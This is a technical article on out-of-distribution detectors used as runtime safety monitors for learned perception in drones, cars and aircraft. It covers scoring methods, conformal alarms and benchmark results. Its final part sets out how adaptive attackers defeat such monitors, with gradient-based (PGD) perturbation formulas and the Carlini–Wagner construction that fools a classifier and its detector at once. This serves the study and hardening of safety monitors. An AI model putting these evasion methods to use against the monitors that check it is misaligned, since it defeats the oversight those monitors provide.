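# Out-of-distribution detection for learned perception under deliberate adversarial manipulation

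## How a detector of unfamiliar inputs is used to keep a learned system safe

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising, while a machine-learning model is running, that an input does not resemble the model's training data. An in-distribution input could plausibly have come from the same source as the training data, while an out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different source. The usual tool is a function that gives each input a familiarity score and flags inputs that score below a threshold. "Novelty detector" covers all such functions, which have many names in the literature, such as OOD detector, anomaly detector and outlier detector.

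Engineers want novelty detectors mainly for machines that act in the physical world, such as cars, aircraft, hospital robots and drones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) surveys the techniques for such machines and finds uses at every stage of development, from checking the training data onwards. During operation, the detector can alert a human operator or trigger a fallback, a simpler and safer behaviour such as stopping or returning to base. Most of the unfamiliar inputs in the survey are unplanned, such as fog, a worn camera mount or a road sign from another country. Handling an opponent who knows about the detector and chooses inputs accordingly is a different and harder problem.

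### Why a network can be confident and wrong

Suppose a drone flies along a road with its camera pointing down. A neural network labels each vehicle as a car, a civilian truck or a military vehicle, and a controller uses the labels to decide which vehicle to follow. The network's last step uses the standard softmax formula to turn three raw scores into percentages that add up to 100. It raises the number *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their total. If a combine harvester comes into view and the raw scores are 1 for car, 2 for civilian truck and 6 for military vehicle, the network assigns 97.6% to military vehicle and the remaining 2.4% to the other two labels.

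The formula has no output for "none of these". Training also pushed the raw scores towards sensible values only for inputs similar to the training photographs. For very different inputs, the scores are arbitrary and can be large. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Data*, describe networks as overconfident in wrong answers however unfamiliar the input. One of their examples is the fatal Tesla crash of May 2016 near Williston, Florida, in which, by their account, the vision system mistook the white side of a trailer for bright sky.

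More testing is of limited help. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, point out that a network learns from examples, so there is no written specification of "truck" to test it against, and that there are far too many possible images to test them all. Designers therefore accept that the network will sometimes fail, and add a separate component to limit the damage.

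### Runtime assurance

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches an untrusted controller during operation and hands control to a trusted one when some condition fails. The method does not require a neural network. In the example that opens the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021), the untrusted controller was an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a turn of nearly nine g in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic collision-avoidance system then levelled the wings and pulled up, with less than 3,000 feet to spare.

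This pattern suits machine learning because the safety proof covers only the monitor and the backup. The proof gets no harder as the main controller grows more complicated, and engineers need not redo it each time they retrain the network. The monitor must act while the backup can still prevent a crash. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not yet hit anything but can no longer brake in time. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes the same pattern, under its older name of Simplex, for cars and drones that run large pretrained models, on the grounds that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole system fails safely.

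The F-16's ground-collision monitor works from the aircraft's physical state, which instruments can measure. The drone's monitor would need to verify that the object on the road really is a truck, but the only component that can identify a truck is the network being monitored. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors often assume this kind of information is available. They observe that a simple laser sensor can confirm that something is in front of a car but cannot distinguish a pedestrian from another vehicle, and that a car that stopped for everything would be of little use. A novelty detector avoids this problem by checking whether the input resembles those the network was trained on, instead of checking the label.

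### One control cycle

Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues describe an emergency-braking system in a driving simulator in *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*. A camera frame arrives every 50 milliseconds. One network estimates the distance to the stopped car ahead, a second learned component sets the brake, and a novelty detector examines the same frame. The car starts about 100 metres away at 90 to 100 km/h and must stop one to three metres short. At 100 km/h, it covers roughly 1.4 metres between frames. The training images contained only light rain (0 to 20 on a scale that runs to 100), so a downpour is out-of-distribution.

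The drone's cycle has the same shape:

1. The camera delivers a frame.
2. The network finds a vehicle and outputs "civilian truck, 97%".
3. The novelty detector computes a familiarity score for the frame, say 0.82.
4. The monitor compares the score with the threshold, say 0.60.
5. Because 0.82 is above 0.60, the label goes through to the controller and the drone carries on.

If fog drifts in and the score drops to 0.41, the system abstains. It discards the label, however confident the network is, and switches to the fallback, in which the drone climbs and flies home. An armed drone would hold fire. In practice, a single odd frame need not trigger the fallback. One version of the Vanderbilt detector keeps a running total of how unusual recent inputs are and raises the alarm only when the total passes a limit, which makes the output steadier but adds some delay.

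*Evaluation of Runtime Monitoring for UAV Emergency Landing* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2022) describes a real system similar to this one. From about 50 metres up, a network labels every pixel of a drone's camera image as road, building, car, person, tree and so on. Software then proposes landing spots, and a monitor accepts or rejects each in turn. The monitor is related to a novelty detector, but it works by re-examining the spot at higher resolution and can add tests of the network's uncertainty. If it rejects every candidate, the drone cuts its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is, possibly above a busy road. The researchers built the system because they wanted something safer than that parachute. A fallback is the least bad option the designers could verify, and each unnecessary use of it carries a risk of harm.

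### Two errors and two metrics

A false alarm is a familiar input that the detector flags. A miss is an unfamiliar or manipulated input that the detector accepts. The term "false positive" is best avoided because it can mean either one. Hodge and colleagues use it for a false alarm, but in the name of the metric FPR95 (false positive rate at 95%) it means a miss.

Suppose engineers test the drone's detector on 1,000 familiar frames and 200 unfamiliar ones. It flags 50 of the familiar frames, a false-alarm rate of 5%, and accepts 40 of the unfamiliar ones, a miss rate of 20%. Raising the threshold would reduce misses but add false alarms. By convention, the FPR95 metric fixes the threshold at the level where 95% of familiar inputs pass and measures the share of unfamiliar inputs that also pass. Lower values are better, and this detector's FPR95 is 20%.

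AUROC measures a detector's performance without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a random familiar input scores as more familiar than a random unfamiliar one. If familiar inputs score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and unfamiliar inputs score 0.6 and 0.3, there are six pairs. The familiar input has the higher score in five of them (the exception is 0.5 against 0.6), so AUROC is about 83%. Random scoring would give 50% on average, and a perfect detector would give 100%.

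Neither the false-alarm rate nor AUROC translates directly into safety. At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-alarm rate means an average of one false alarm per second, or 3,600 an hour, so a drone that acted on every alarm would make no progress. AUROC averages performance over all thresholds, including ones nobody would use. Hodge and colleagues argue that a low miss rate matters more in a safety-critical system than a high AUROC, but that too many false alarms slow the system down and lead its operators to distrust it.

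### Familiar is one thing, safe is another

Designers who use such a detector for safety assume, sometimes without saying so, that the unfamiliar inputs are the dangerous ones. But an unfamiliar input can be safe and a familiar one can be dangerous, so there are four cases.

| | Harmless (the network is right) | Dangerous (the network is wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** | An ordinary truck in daylight. The detector accepts it and the drone carries on. | An ordinary-looking truck that the network labels as military. The detector accepts it and the drone acts on the error. |
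| **Unfamiliar** | A truck in a colour absent from the training data, which the network still labels correctly. The detector flags it and the drone goes home for nothing. | A combine harvester that the network labels as military. The detector flags it and the fallback prevents harm. |

The detector's score separates the rows of this table but not the columns. The top-right cell is not a detection error, because the truck is familiar and the detector accepted it.

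In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested how many of a network's errors a perfect novelty detector would stop. They simulated this detector by giving it the right answer for every image, familiar or not. When the unfamiliar images showed classes that the network had never learned, the detector still let through more than 7% of the errors in most of their experiments. These were errors on familiar images, so no improvement in novelty detection would eliminate them. The exact share depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar images in the test, so the 7% figure should not be generalized. They also found that brightening ordinary test photographs by a factor of two lowered the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, and it is unclear whether such photographs count as out-of-distribution.

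*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) gives figures for all four cells, from tests of a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The detector was deliberately simple and compared brightness, colour saturation and two other image statistics with the training range. Of all 2,212 ordinary test images, 4.1% were flagged and the network was wrong, 15.0% were flagged and it was right, 16.1% were accepted and it was wrong, and 64.8% were accepted and it was right. The network therefore erred on about 21% of the flagged images and about 20% of the accepted ones, so on ordinary images a flag was almost no help in predicting errors. The detector did far better on some kinds of artificially degraded images. With medium noise, the network failed on 60% of images and the detector flagged every image,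 including those the network got right. With medium "frosted" blur, the network failed on 38.6% of images, but the failures that the detector flagged amounted to only 6.0% of all images.

Unfamiliarity is an imperfect sign of danger, and a detector's output is an even less reliable one in practice, because most detectors do not measure unfamiliarity directly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that they instead test whether an input produces unusual internal features or an unconfident prediction.

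### When somebody chooses the input

Hodge and colleagues sort accidental shifts into two broad kinds. In a covariate shift, the same things look different, as when night falls, a lens blurs, or an owner ships an American car to Britain. In a semantic shift, the things themselves or their meanings change, as when a new type of vehicle appears on the road. Either can be severe, but accidental shifts are not designed to evade the detector's threshold, so engineers can collect examples, estimate how often the detector misses them, and plan around that rate.

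A detector's average miss rate does not predict how often it will fail against an opponent who chooses the inputs. Suppose a detector accepts only 10 of 1,000 unfamiliar vehicles, a miss rate of 1%. That may be tolerable if the drone encounters vehicles by chance. But an opponent who finds out which ten get through will send one of those every time, raising the miss rate to 100%. *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack* (Al-Eryani, 2026) makes a similar point about mobile phone networks, where runtime assurance is the leading proposal for admitting learned controllers safely. The published safety guarantees it surveys assume that the monitor makes either no errors or random ones, an assumption that does not hold against a deliberate adversary.

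Attackers can have different goals. Karunanayake and colleagues separate attacks on the classifier from attacks on the detector, which can make unfamiliar inputs look familiar or familiar inputs look unfamiliar. The owner of a military truck may want the network to output "civilian truck" without triggering the detector, or may want to drive something quite new past the drone without being flagged. An attacker may also want familiar scenes to trigger the detector so that the drone keeps going home.

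Opponents also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the network and the detector, including the threshold, and can compute the effect of any change before trying it. An attacker with query access can submit images and read the output, which may be the full score or only "accepted" or "flagged". Someone who recovers a crashed drone has a level of access between these two. They may be able to read the network from its memory, and if not, they can still show it images in private for as long as they like. The least informed opponent watches from the ground and notes which vehicles the drone follows and when it turns back. Any of these opponents becomes an adaptive attacker by designing the input to account for the detector as well as the classifier.

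Opponents also differ in what they can reach. Some can change only the scene, with paint, netting, a decoy or a trailer parked at an odd angle. Others can interfere with the signal entering the sensor, for instance by shining a laser at the lens. An opponent with access to the data stream can alter individual pixels or replace live frames with old recordings. Cryptographic signatures help against tampering with the data stream but not against changes to the scene. Al-Eryani describes a similar problem, in which a phone accurately reports bad reception that its owner has deliberately caused. The report passes every authenticity check, and the controller still reacts as the attacker intended.

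## How detectors score unfamiliarity and what their error rates promise

An opponent who wants to get past a novelty detector needs an input with an acceptable score, and how hard that is depends on how the detector computes the score. Most detectors use the classifier's own confidence, the input's distance from the training data, an estimate of how probable the input is, or which neurons it activates. Each kind of score is wrong for some inputs even when nobody is trying to fool the detector.

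### Classifier confidence

The simplest score is the top softmax percentage itself, known as the maximum softmax probability. If the network's raw scores for its *K* classes are $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the familiarity score is

$$S(x) = \max_k \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The combine harvester with raw scores of 1, 2 and 6 gets a confidence score of 97.6% and passes any reasonable threshold. Engineers still use this confidence score because networks are, on average, less confident about unfamiliar images.

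Softmax depends only on the differences between raw scores. Scores of −4, −3 and 1 also give 97.6%, although the network responded much more weakly to every class. Two common alternatives keep the overall level. The maximum logit is simply the largest raw score, here 6 in the first case and 1 in the second. The energy score combines all the classes:

$$S(x) = \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

It gives 6.02 and 1.02, so it barely differs from the maximum logit when one class dominates. Liang, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the maximum logit ignores the other classes and that softmax discards the size of the logits. They propose using the average gap between the largest logit and the rest, which is 4.5 for the harvester.

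All these scores measure how clearly one class stands out, which is only loosely related to familiarity. Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested this on 56 versions of the same image classifier in *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026). The maximum softmax probability separated unfamiliar images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with an AUROC of only 67.7%. It was better at separating the network's right answers from its wrong ones (84.8%). That is arguably useful in a safety monitor, since wrong labels cause harm, but it does not help with the harvester, where the network is wrong and confident.

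### Distance in feature space

Just before its final layer, a network has condensed the image into a list of numbers called features. A second family of detectors compares these with the features of the training images. The Mahalanobis score takes the average feature list $\mu_c$ of each class and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how features usually vary together, and computes

$$d(x) = \min_c \, (f(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (f(x)-\mu_c)$$

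where $f(x)$ is the new input's feature list. A large value means a strange input. The matrix in the middle measures each deviation against its normal spread. If one feature typically varies by 1 and another, unrelated to it, by 10, a deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first and only 0.25 in the second.

The Mahalanobis formula assumes that every class forms a single cloud with the same elliptical shape. Nearest-neighbour scores drop that assumption and use the distance to the *k*-th closest training example, or the sum of the distances to the *k* closest. This requires storing the training features and searching them for every frame. A third option, deep support vector data description (SVDD), trains a separate network $\phi$ to map all training images close to a fixed centre *c*, and scores a new image by its squared distance from that centre, $\lVert \phi(x)-c \rVert^2$.

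A classifier learns features that tell its own classes apart, and it may discard everything else. Suppose the drone's network recognises military vehicles mainly by a drab colour and a long, boxy outline. A drab harvester's features could then fall among those of the military vehicles, and every distance would be small. A nearest-neighbour score still depends on the features the network encodes, although in Krumpl and colleagues' tests misclassification affected it much less than it affected softmax. The nearest-neighbour score's AUROC was 89.1% against correctly classified images and 84.0% against misclassified ones.

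### Density and reconstruction

Modeling the images themselves seems more direct. A density model is a generative network that learns from the training images a function *p*(*x*), the probability per unit of volume at image *x*. The detector flags an input when *p*(*x*) is low.

A related method is the variational autoencoder (VAE). One half of the network compresses an image into a range of plausible short codes, and the other half rebuilds the image from a code drawn from that range. The strangeness score is the squared difference between the original and the copy, $\lVert x-\hat{x} \rVert^2$. Designers hope that a network trained only on familiar images will rebuild unfamiliar ones badly. But it can also rebuild small, rare details in an ordinary scene badly, and it can rebuild a plain image such as a blank wall well even when the image is unfamiliar.

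Density models can assign higher likelihood to unfamiliar images than to familiar ones. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and tested it on photographs of house numbers from the SVHN dataset. They measured likelihood in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image. Unseen CIFAR-10 photographs averaged 3.464 and the house numbers 2.389. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so a gap of 1.075 bits per number makes the typical density about 2^3,300 times higher for the house numbers. Images of a single flat colour scored as likelier still, at 0.589.

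Two other types of generative model had the same error, and averaging five copies of Glow did not correct it. But a model trained on house numbers did not assign the CIFAR-10 photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Nalisnick and colleagues' explanation is that the house-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 but vary less around them. They approximated the difference in average log-density between foreign images *q* and training images *p\** as

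$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Tr}\{\nabla^2 \log p(x_0)\,(\Sigma_q - \Sigma_{p^*})\}$$

Here $x_0$ is the shared average, the first factor describes how the log-density curves around it, and the bracket is the difference in variation. If the log-density is shaped like a hill that peaks near the average, images that vary less sit closer to the top. For a restricted version of Glow, the approximation gives house numbers the higher likelihood whatever the trained parameter values. It assumes equal averages, which was roughly true here. It also implies that fading images towards mid-grey should make them likelier, and in a test it did. Fog fades images too, so a density model on the drone might rate a foggy frame as more familiar than a clear one.

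In high dimensions, the densest point of a distribution can look unlike a typical sample. A standard normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples lie about 55 units away (the square root of 3,072). One proposed fix, the typicality test, flags inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density.

Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that neither a better model nor a typicality test solves the underlying problem. They suppose that the detector has the true density, with no estimation error at all, and ask what happens when someone records the same data differently. If *f* is a reversible change of format, the density changes according to

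$$p_{f(X)}(f(x)) = p_X(x)\,\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\right|^{-1}$$

The last factor is local stretching. Density falls where the new format spreads values apart and rises where it squeezes them together. Suppose the brightness of a scene is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, so every level has density 1. If the camera stores the square of the brightness instead, a scene with brightness 0.1 has density 5 and one with brightness 0.9 has density 0.56, so the darker scene now looks nine times as "likely" even though the scenes haven't changed.

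Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable reversible format can give the points almost any density ranking. In two or more dimensions, another can swap the densities of one ordinary point and one outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. In their example with ordinary pixels, nearly all the pixels are shades of black and about one in a thousand is white. The black shades fill a volume of colour space a thousand times larger than the white ones do, so black and white have the same density. The detector therefore misses the white pixels, which a person would pick out, and flags only a rare dark grey that the eye can hardly find.

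How much this matters in practice is open to dispute. Le Lan and Dinh concede that hardly anyone picks a format to confuse a detector, though they note that manufacturers tune cameras for purposes unrelated to anomaly detection. They also assume that the true density is above zero everywhere. A concurrent analysis they cite assumes instead that familiar and unfamiliar images never overlap, and it attributes the house-number result to estimation error. Either way, a low density alone does not identify a foreign image. Dividing by a second density that describes the expected anomalies removes the dependence on format, but the designer must then guess what the anomalies will look like, and an opponent can send images that don't fit that guess.

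### Records of neuron activation

Methods in the fourth family record only which neurons are active, not how strongly they respond. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) ran the training images through a trained network and recorded, for one late layer, a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. For each class, they stored the patterns of all correctly classified images. During operation, the monitor flags an input if its pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

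An exact match is too strict, so the monitor also accepts patterns that differ in at most γ positions. If the list holds 001 and γ is 1, then 101, 011 and 000 also pass. Raising γ reduces false alarms but lets more of the network's errors through. In a test on handwritten digits, the network misclassified 1.19% of the images. With γ at 0, the monitor flagged 7.66% of images, and the network was wrong on 10.7% of those. With γ at 2, it flagged only 0.6%, and the network was wrong on 31.7% of those. This works out to catching about 69% of the network's errors with γ at 0 and about 16% with γ at 2.

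All those images came from the familiar source, so the experiment gives no miss rate for unfamiliar ones. Cheng and colleagues stress that a flag is always genuine, because the monitor raises one only when no stored pattern is close enough. The absence of a flag proves much less, because two very different images can activate the same neurons, and the monitor cannot tell them apart. Later designs add proofs about small changes to the input.

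### What a conformal alarm level guarantees

None of these scores comes with a natural threshold. Nothing about a Mahalanobis distance of 40 shows whether it is alarming. Conformal anomaly detection converts any score into an alarm with a known false-alarm rate:

1. Choose a strangeness score, where higher means stranger, and finish all its training.
2. Take *n* familiar inputs that played no part in the training and compute their scores. These are the calibration scores.
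3. Compute the score of the new input.
4. Calculate the p-value, *p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as strange) / (*n* + 1).
5. Raise the alarm if *p* is no higher than the chosen level, such as 5%.

Suppose the drone's engineers keep 199 calibration scores. If 30 of them are at least as high as a new frame's score, the frame's p-value is (1 + 30)/200, or 15.5%, and the frame passes. If only three are at least as high, the p-value is (1 + 3)/200, or 2%, and the detector flags the frame. At a 5% threshold, the detector flags a frame when at most nine calibration scores match or exceed the frame's score, because (1 + 9)/200 is exactly 5%.

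The guarantee comes from ranking the new score among the 199 old ones. If the new frame is familiar, its score is equally likely to take any of the 200 ranks (ignoring ties). The alarm goes off for the ten strangest ranks, so the false-alarm probability is 10/200, however the score is computed. When the target rate does not correspond to a whole number of ranks, the true rate is slightly below the target. For 150 calibration scores and a 5% level, the bounds in *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) put the rate between 7/151, or 4.6%, and 5%.

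The phrase "no special reason" stands for a condition called exchangeability. Inputs are exchangeable if shuffling their order would not change the probability of seeing them. Independent draws from a single source meet this condition, but it fails when the calibration frames come from dry roads in June and the test frames come from wet roads in November. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) adds a second condition, that the scoring rule must stay the same for both calibration and test inputs. Engineers who adjust the rule after looking at its calibration results lose the guarantee.

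Even when both conditions hold, the 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineers might have drawn. A particular set of 199 frames may contain too few or too many strange ones, so the true false-alarm rate for that set will usually lie between about 2% and 8%. A larger set narrows the range.

The guarantee limits false alarms, not misses. A detector that assigns scores at random satisfies every condition above and raises false alarms on exactly 5% of familiar frames, but it also flags only 5% of unfamiliar frames and misses the other 95%. A conformal alarm built on Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model would do even worse, since it would meet the false-alarm guarantee on CIFAR-10 photographs while scoring most house numbers as less unfamiliar than those photographs. Detection depends entirely on the underlying score. The theorem also doesn't cover an opponent's inputs, because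 they are not exchangeable with the calibration data.

### Pooling evidence over successive frames

A 5% false-alarm rate is unworkable at 20 frames a second, so some detectors wait for several strange frames before raising an alarm. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, built such detectors for the simulated emergency-braking system described earlier. They used 8,160 training images and 2,040 calibration images, and tried both VAE reconstruction error and SVDD distance as strangeness scores. Their p-value omits the 1 added in the formula, which makes little difference with 2,040 calibration scores.

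To pool the p-values, they used a martingale, which works like a gambler's winnings in a fair game. The gambler starts with one unit and, after each p-value, multiplies the total by $\varepsilon p^{\varepsilon-1}$, where ε is a number between 0 and 1. If the p-values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average multiplier is exactly 1. With ε at 0.5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves the total unchanged, a p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, and ten of the latter in a row multiply it by nearly ten million. Ten p-values of 0.5 shrink it to about 0.03. Cai and Koutsoukos averaged over all values of ε to avoid having to choose one:

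$$M = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^{N} \varepsilon\, p_i^{\varepsilon-1}\, d\varepsilon$$

The two detectors obtain their *N* p-values differently. The SVDD version uses the last *N* frames and raises the alarm when log *M* passes a limit. The VAE version rebuilds a single frame *N* times, with slight random variation, and gets a p-value from each copy. For each frame, it adds log *M* to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, never letting the total fall below zero. It raises the alarm when the total passes a limit. With an allowance of 6 and a limit of 156, one of the tested combinations, a steady log *M* of 20 would set off the alarm on the twelfth frame.

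In 92 of 200 simulated approaches to a stopped car, the rain grew heavier than any in the training data. The detectors caught all 92 and raised false alarms in zero to two of the other 108 runs, depending on the settings. The average delay was 12 to 21 frames after the rain passed the training limit, or 0.6 to 1.04 seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 17 to 29 metres in that time. However, the rain grew gradually, so the distance estimates were not yet badly wrong when it passed the limit. In one plotted run, the error eventually reached almost 11 metres and the car hit the stopped car.

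These results are good, but the test was narrow. Cai and Koutsoukos searched for settings that kept the average delay below 25 frames, so the zeros partly reflect tuning for this kind of rain. A detector with a true miss rate of around 3% could also plausibly have no misses in 92 runs. With 20 copies per frame, the VAE detector took about 75 milliseconds to process each frame, too slow to keep up with a new frame every 50 milliseconds. The SVDD detector took only about 2 milliseconds.

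The pooled alarm also lacks the guarantee that a single p-value has. All the p-values depend on the same calibration set, so if that set contains too few strange images, every later p-value will tend to be too low. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes this dependence, and *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) shows that it invalidates Fisher's combination test, a standard way of merging p-values. Successive video frames are also nearly identical, so if one frame of an ordinary road looks strange, the next nine probably will too. In one normal run, a speed-limit sign that the VAE rebuilt badly pushed the p-values down until the car had passed it.

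The first paper stated that the p-values from the VAE's copies were independent and uniformly distributed. Cai and Koutsoukos (2022), in *Real-time out-of-distribution detection in cyber-physical systems with learning-enabled components*, withdrew that claim because the copies all derive from one frame and do not come from the same distribution as the calibration images. They kept the method as a heuristic. For the SVDD version, they chose a window long enough for the correlation between scores to fall below 0.1, about ten frames in the braking test. No theorem therefore guarantees either detector's false-alarm rate, so it has to be measured.

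The follow-up also tested the method on real driving footage, using a cloudy motorway drive for training and a sunny residential one as the unfamiliar case. Across 50 familiar and 50 unfamiliar clips, there were no false alarms and at most one miss, with average delays of 10 to 16 frames at seven frames a second. The two settings differ in almost every way, so this was an easy test. The follow-up also timed a nearest-neighbour search on the raw braking images, which took about two seconds per frame, too slow for braking.

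Both papers include attacks in which black lines painted on a simulated road steered a self-driving car off course. The detectors flagged all 105 attacked runs, 69 of which ended in a crash. But the lines were designed to fool only the steering network. Cai and Koutsoukos left open whether the detectors would still flag lines designed to fool them as well.

### Results on clean benchmarks

Benchmarks test many detectors on the same images, none of which have been altered to fool them. Liang and colleagues used a network trained on CIFAR-10 and tested it with six collections of unfamiliar images, including the house numbers and CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs of other objects. All figures are percentages.

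| Score | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | FPR95, house numbers | FPR95, average of six | AUROC, average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 53 | 26 | 37 | 89.8 |
| Maximum logit | 67 | 35 | 48 | 89.9 |
| Energy | 67 | 35 | 48 | 90.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 53 | 26 | 38 | 87.9 |
| Average logit gap | 49 | 25 | 35 | 90.6 |

The energy score has a marginally better AUROC than maximum softmax. But at the usual threshold, which accepts 95% of familiar images, it also accepts 48% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 37% for maximum softmax. An engineer who chose by AUROC would therefore have picked the worse detector. Training on an extra collection of unfamiliar images lowered the average share of unfamiliar images accepted at that threshold (FPR95) to 15%. The rate was 1% on house numbers but still 36% on CIFAR-100.

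Detection gets harder as the number of familiar classes grows. Liang and colleagues also tested CLIP, a widely used model trained on captioned images, on the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet without further training. Using their best score, the detector still accepted 75% of unfamiliar images, averaged over three test sets, compared with 44% when only 100 of the classes counted as familiar. This is probably because an unfamiliar object has more known classes it could resemble.

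The results also depend on how engineers trained the classifier. Krumpl and colleagues ran 21 detectors on their 56 classifiers, which shared one architecture (ResNet-50) and one training collection (ImageNet) and differed mainly in training method. Average AUROC rose with classifier accuracy up to 76.2%, the accuracy of the standard version, then declined slightly. Many researchers had assumed that a more accurate classifier makes novelty detection easier. Modern training methods often blend pairs of training images or use other techniques to prevent overconfident predictions. These techniques compress the features and narrow the range of the top raw scores, which makes familiar and unfamiliar images harder to tell apart.

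No detector was best for every classifier. The particular pairing of detector and training method accounted for 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either did alone, while the type of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%. SCALE, which rescales the network's internal activity, had the best average rank but did poorly with some classifiers. GRAM, which uses correlations between features at several depths in the network, was steadier and averaged only 1.7 points below its result on the standard classifier. The study covers one architecture in depth, although a preliminary check on a newer type of network agreed with the main findings.

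Runtime assurance is attractive partly because engineers can retrain the main network without redoing the safety proof. A detector that uses the network's raw scores or features weakens this advantage, because its behavior changes whenever the network does. An update that improves the network's accuracy can raise the detector's miss rate, and engineers will find out only if they recalibrate and retest the detector.

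## Attacks computed against the detector's score, and attempts to harden it

Clean benchmarks don't test against an adaptive attacker, who can raise or lower the familiarity score by changing the input. The attack requires control over individual pixel values, and therefore access to the drone's data stream.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Call the image *x*, the detector's familiarity score *S*, and the change to the image δ. The attacker may change each pixel value by at most ε, the perturbation budget. To get an unfamiliar image accepted, the attacker looks for the change that achieves

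$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} S(x+\delta)$$

and to get a familiar image flagged, the attacker looks for the minimum instead. The bars with the infinity sign denote the largest change to any single value. Brightness in an ordinary image file runs from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 allows eight levels up or down, about 3% of the range. If an unfamiliar vehicle scores 0.41 on the drone's detector and the threshold is 0.60, the attacker only has to find 0.19 within that budget.

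Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, define a detector's error under attack as the average of two rates: the share of familiar images for which some permitted change causes a false alarm, and the share of unfamiliar images for which some permitted change causes a miss. Nobody can try every permitted change, so an experiment gives only a lower bound on this error, and a failed attack may mean only that the search was poor.

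### Projected gradient descent

The standard search method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The gradient of the score, written $\nabla_x S$, lists how fast the score would rise if each pixel value rose slightly. A white-box attacker can compute it with the same procedure that engineers use to train networks. Each step of the attack is

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x S(x_t))\big)$$

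The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves up or down by the step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value that has moved further than ε from the original or left the valid brightness range. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Suppose a pixel starts at 100, with a budget of eight levels and a step of two. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value goes to 102, 104, 106 and 108 and then stays there, because the projection turns 110 back into 108. Experiments typically use 10 to 1,000 steps.

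Tiny changes to an image can be enough to shift the detector's score because the attacker can change many numbers at once, 3,072 of them in even a small CIFAR-10 photograph. Suppose that, with brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, the score changes at a rate of 0.2 for each number, rising with some and falling with others. Moving every number by 1/255 in whichever direction raises the score adds about 3,072 × 0.2 / 255, or 2.4. The effects of random noise of the same size mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by about 0.04. A detector can therefore work reliably under ordinary camera noise and still fail against a computed change that is no larger.

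Chen and colleagues used PGD to attack detectors that rely on softmax confidence. For an unfamiliar image, the attack lowers the entropy of the softmax percentages, a measure of how evenly they are spread. Percentages of 40, 35 and 25 have an entropy of 1.08, while percentages of 98, 1 and 1 have an entropy of 0.11. Lowering the entropy raises the network's apparent confidence, so the detector accepts the image. For a familiar image, the attack pushes the percentages towards an even split.

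### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Researchers met this problem early with detectors of adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten detectors from seven papers. Several work much like novelty detectors, for instance by comparing an image's features with those of the training images. They considered attackers who did not know about the detector, who knew everything about it, or who knew its method but not its trained parameters.

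An informed attacker wants a wrong label and no alarm. Carlini and Wagner combined the two goals by treating the alarm as one more class. Suppose the classifier has raw scores $Z_F(x)_j$ for its *N* classes, and the detector's output $Z_D(x)$ is positive when it raises the alarm. The extra class then gets the score

$$G(x)_{N+1} = (Z_D(x)+1)\cdot\max_j Z_F(x)_j$$

If the top raw score is 6, the alarm class scores 9 when the detector's output is 0.5, which is enough to raise the alarm, but only 3 when the output is −0.5. An ordinary attack that makes one chosen class score higher than all the others, including the alarm class, will therefore also evade the detector.

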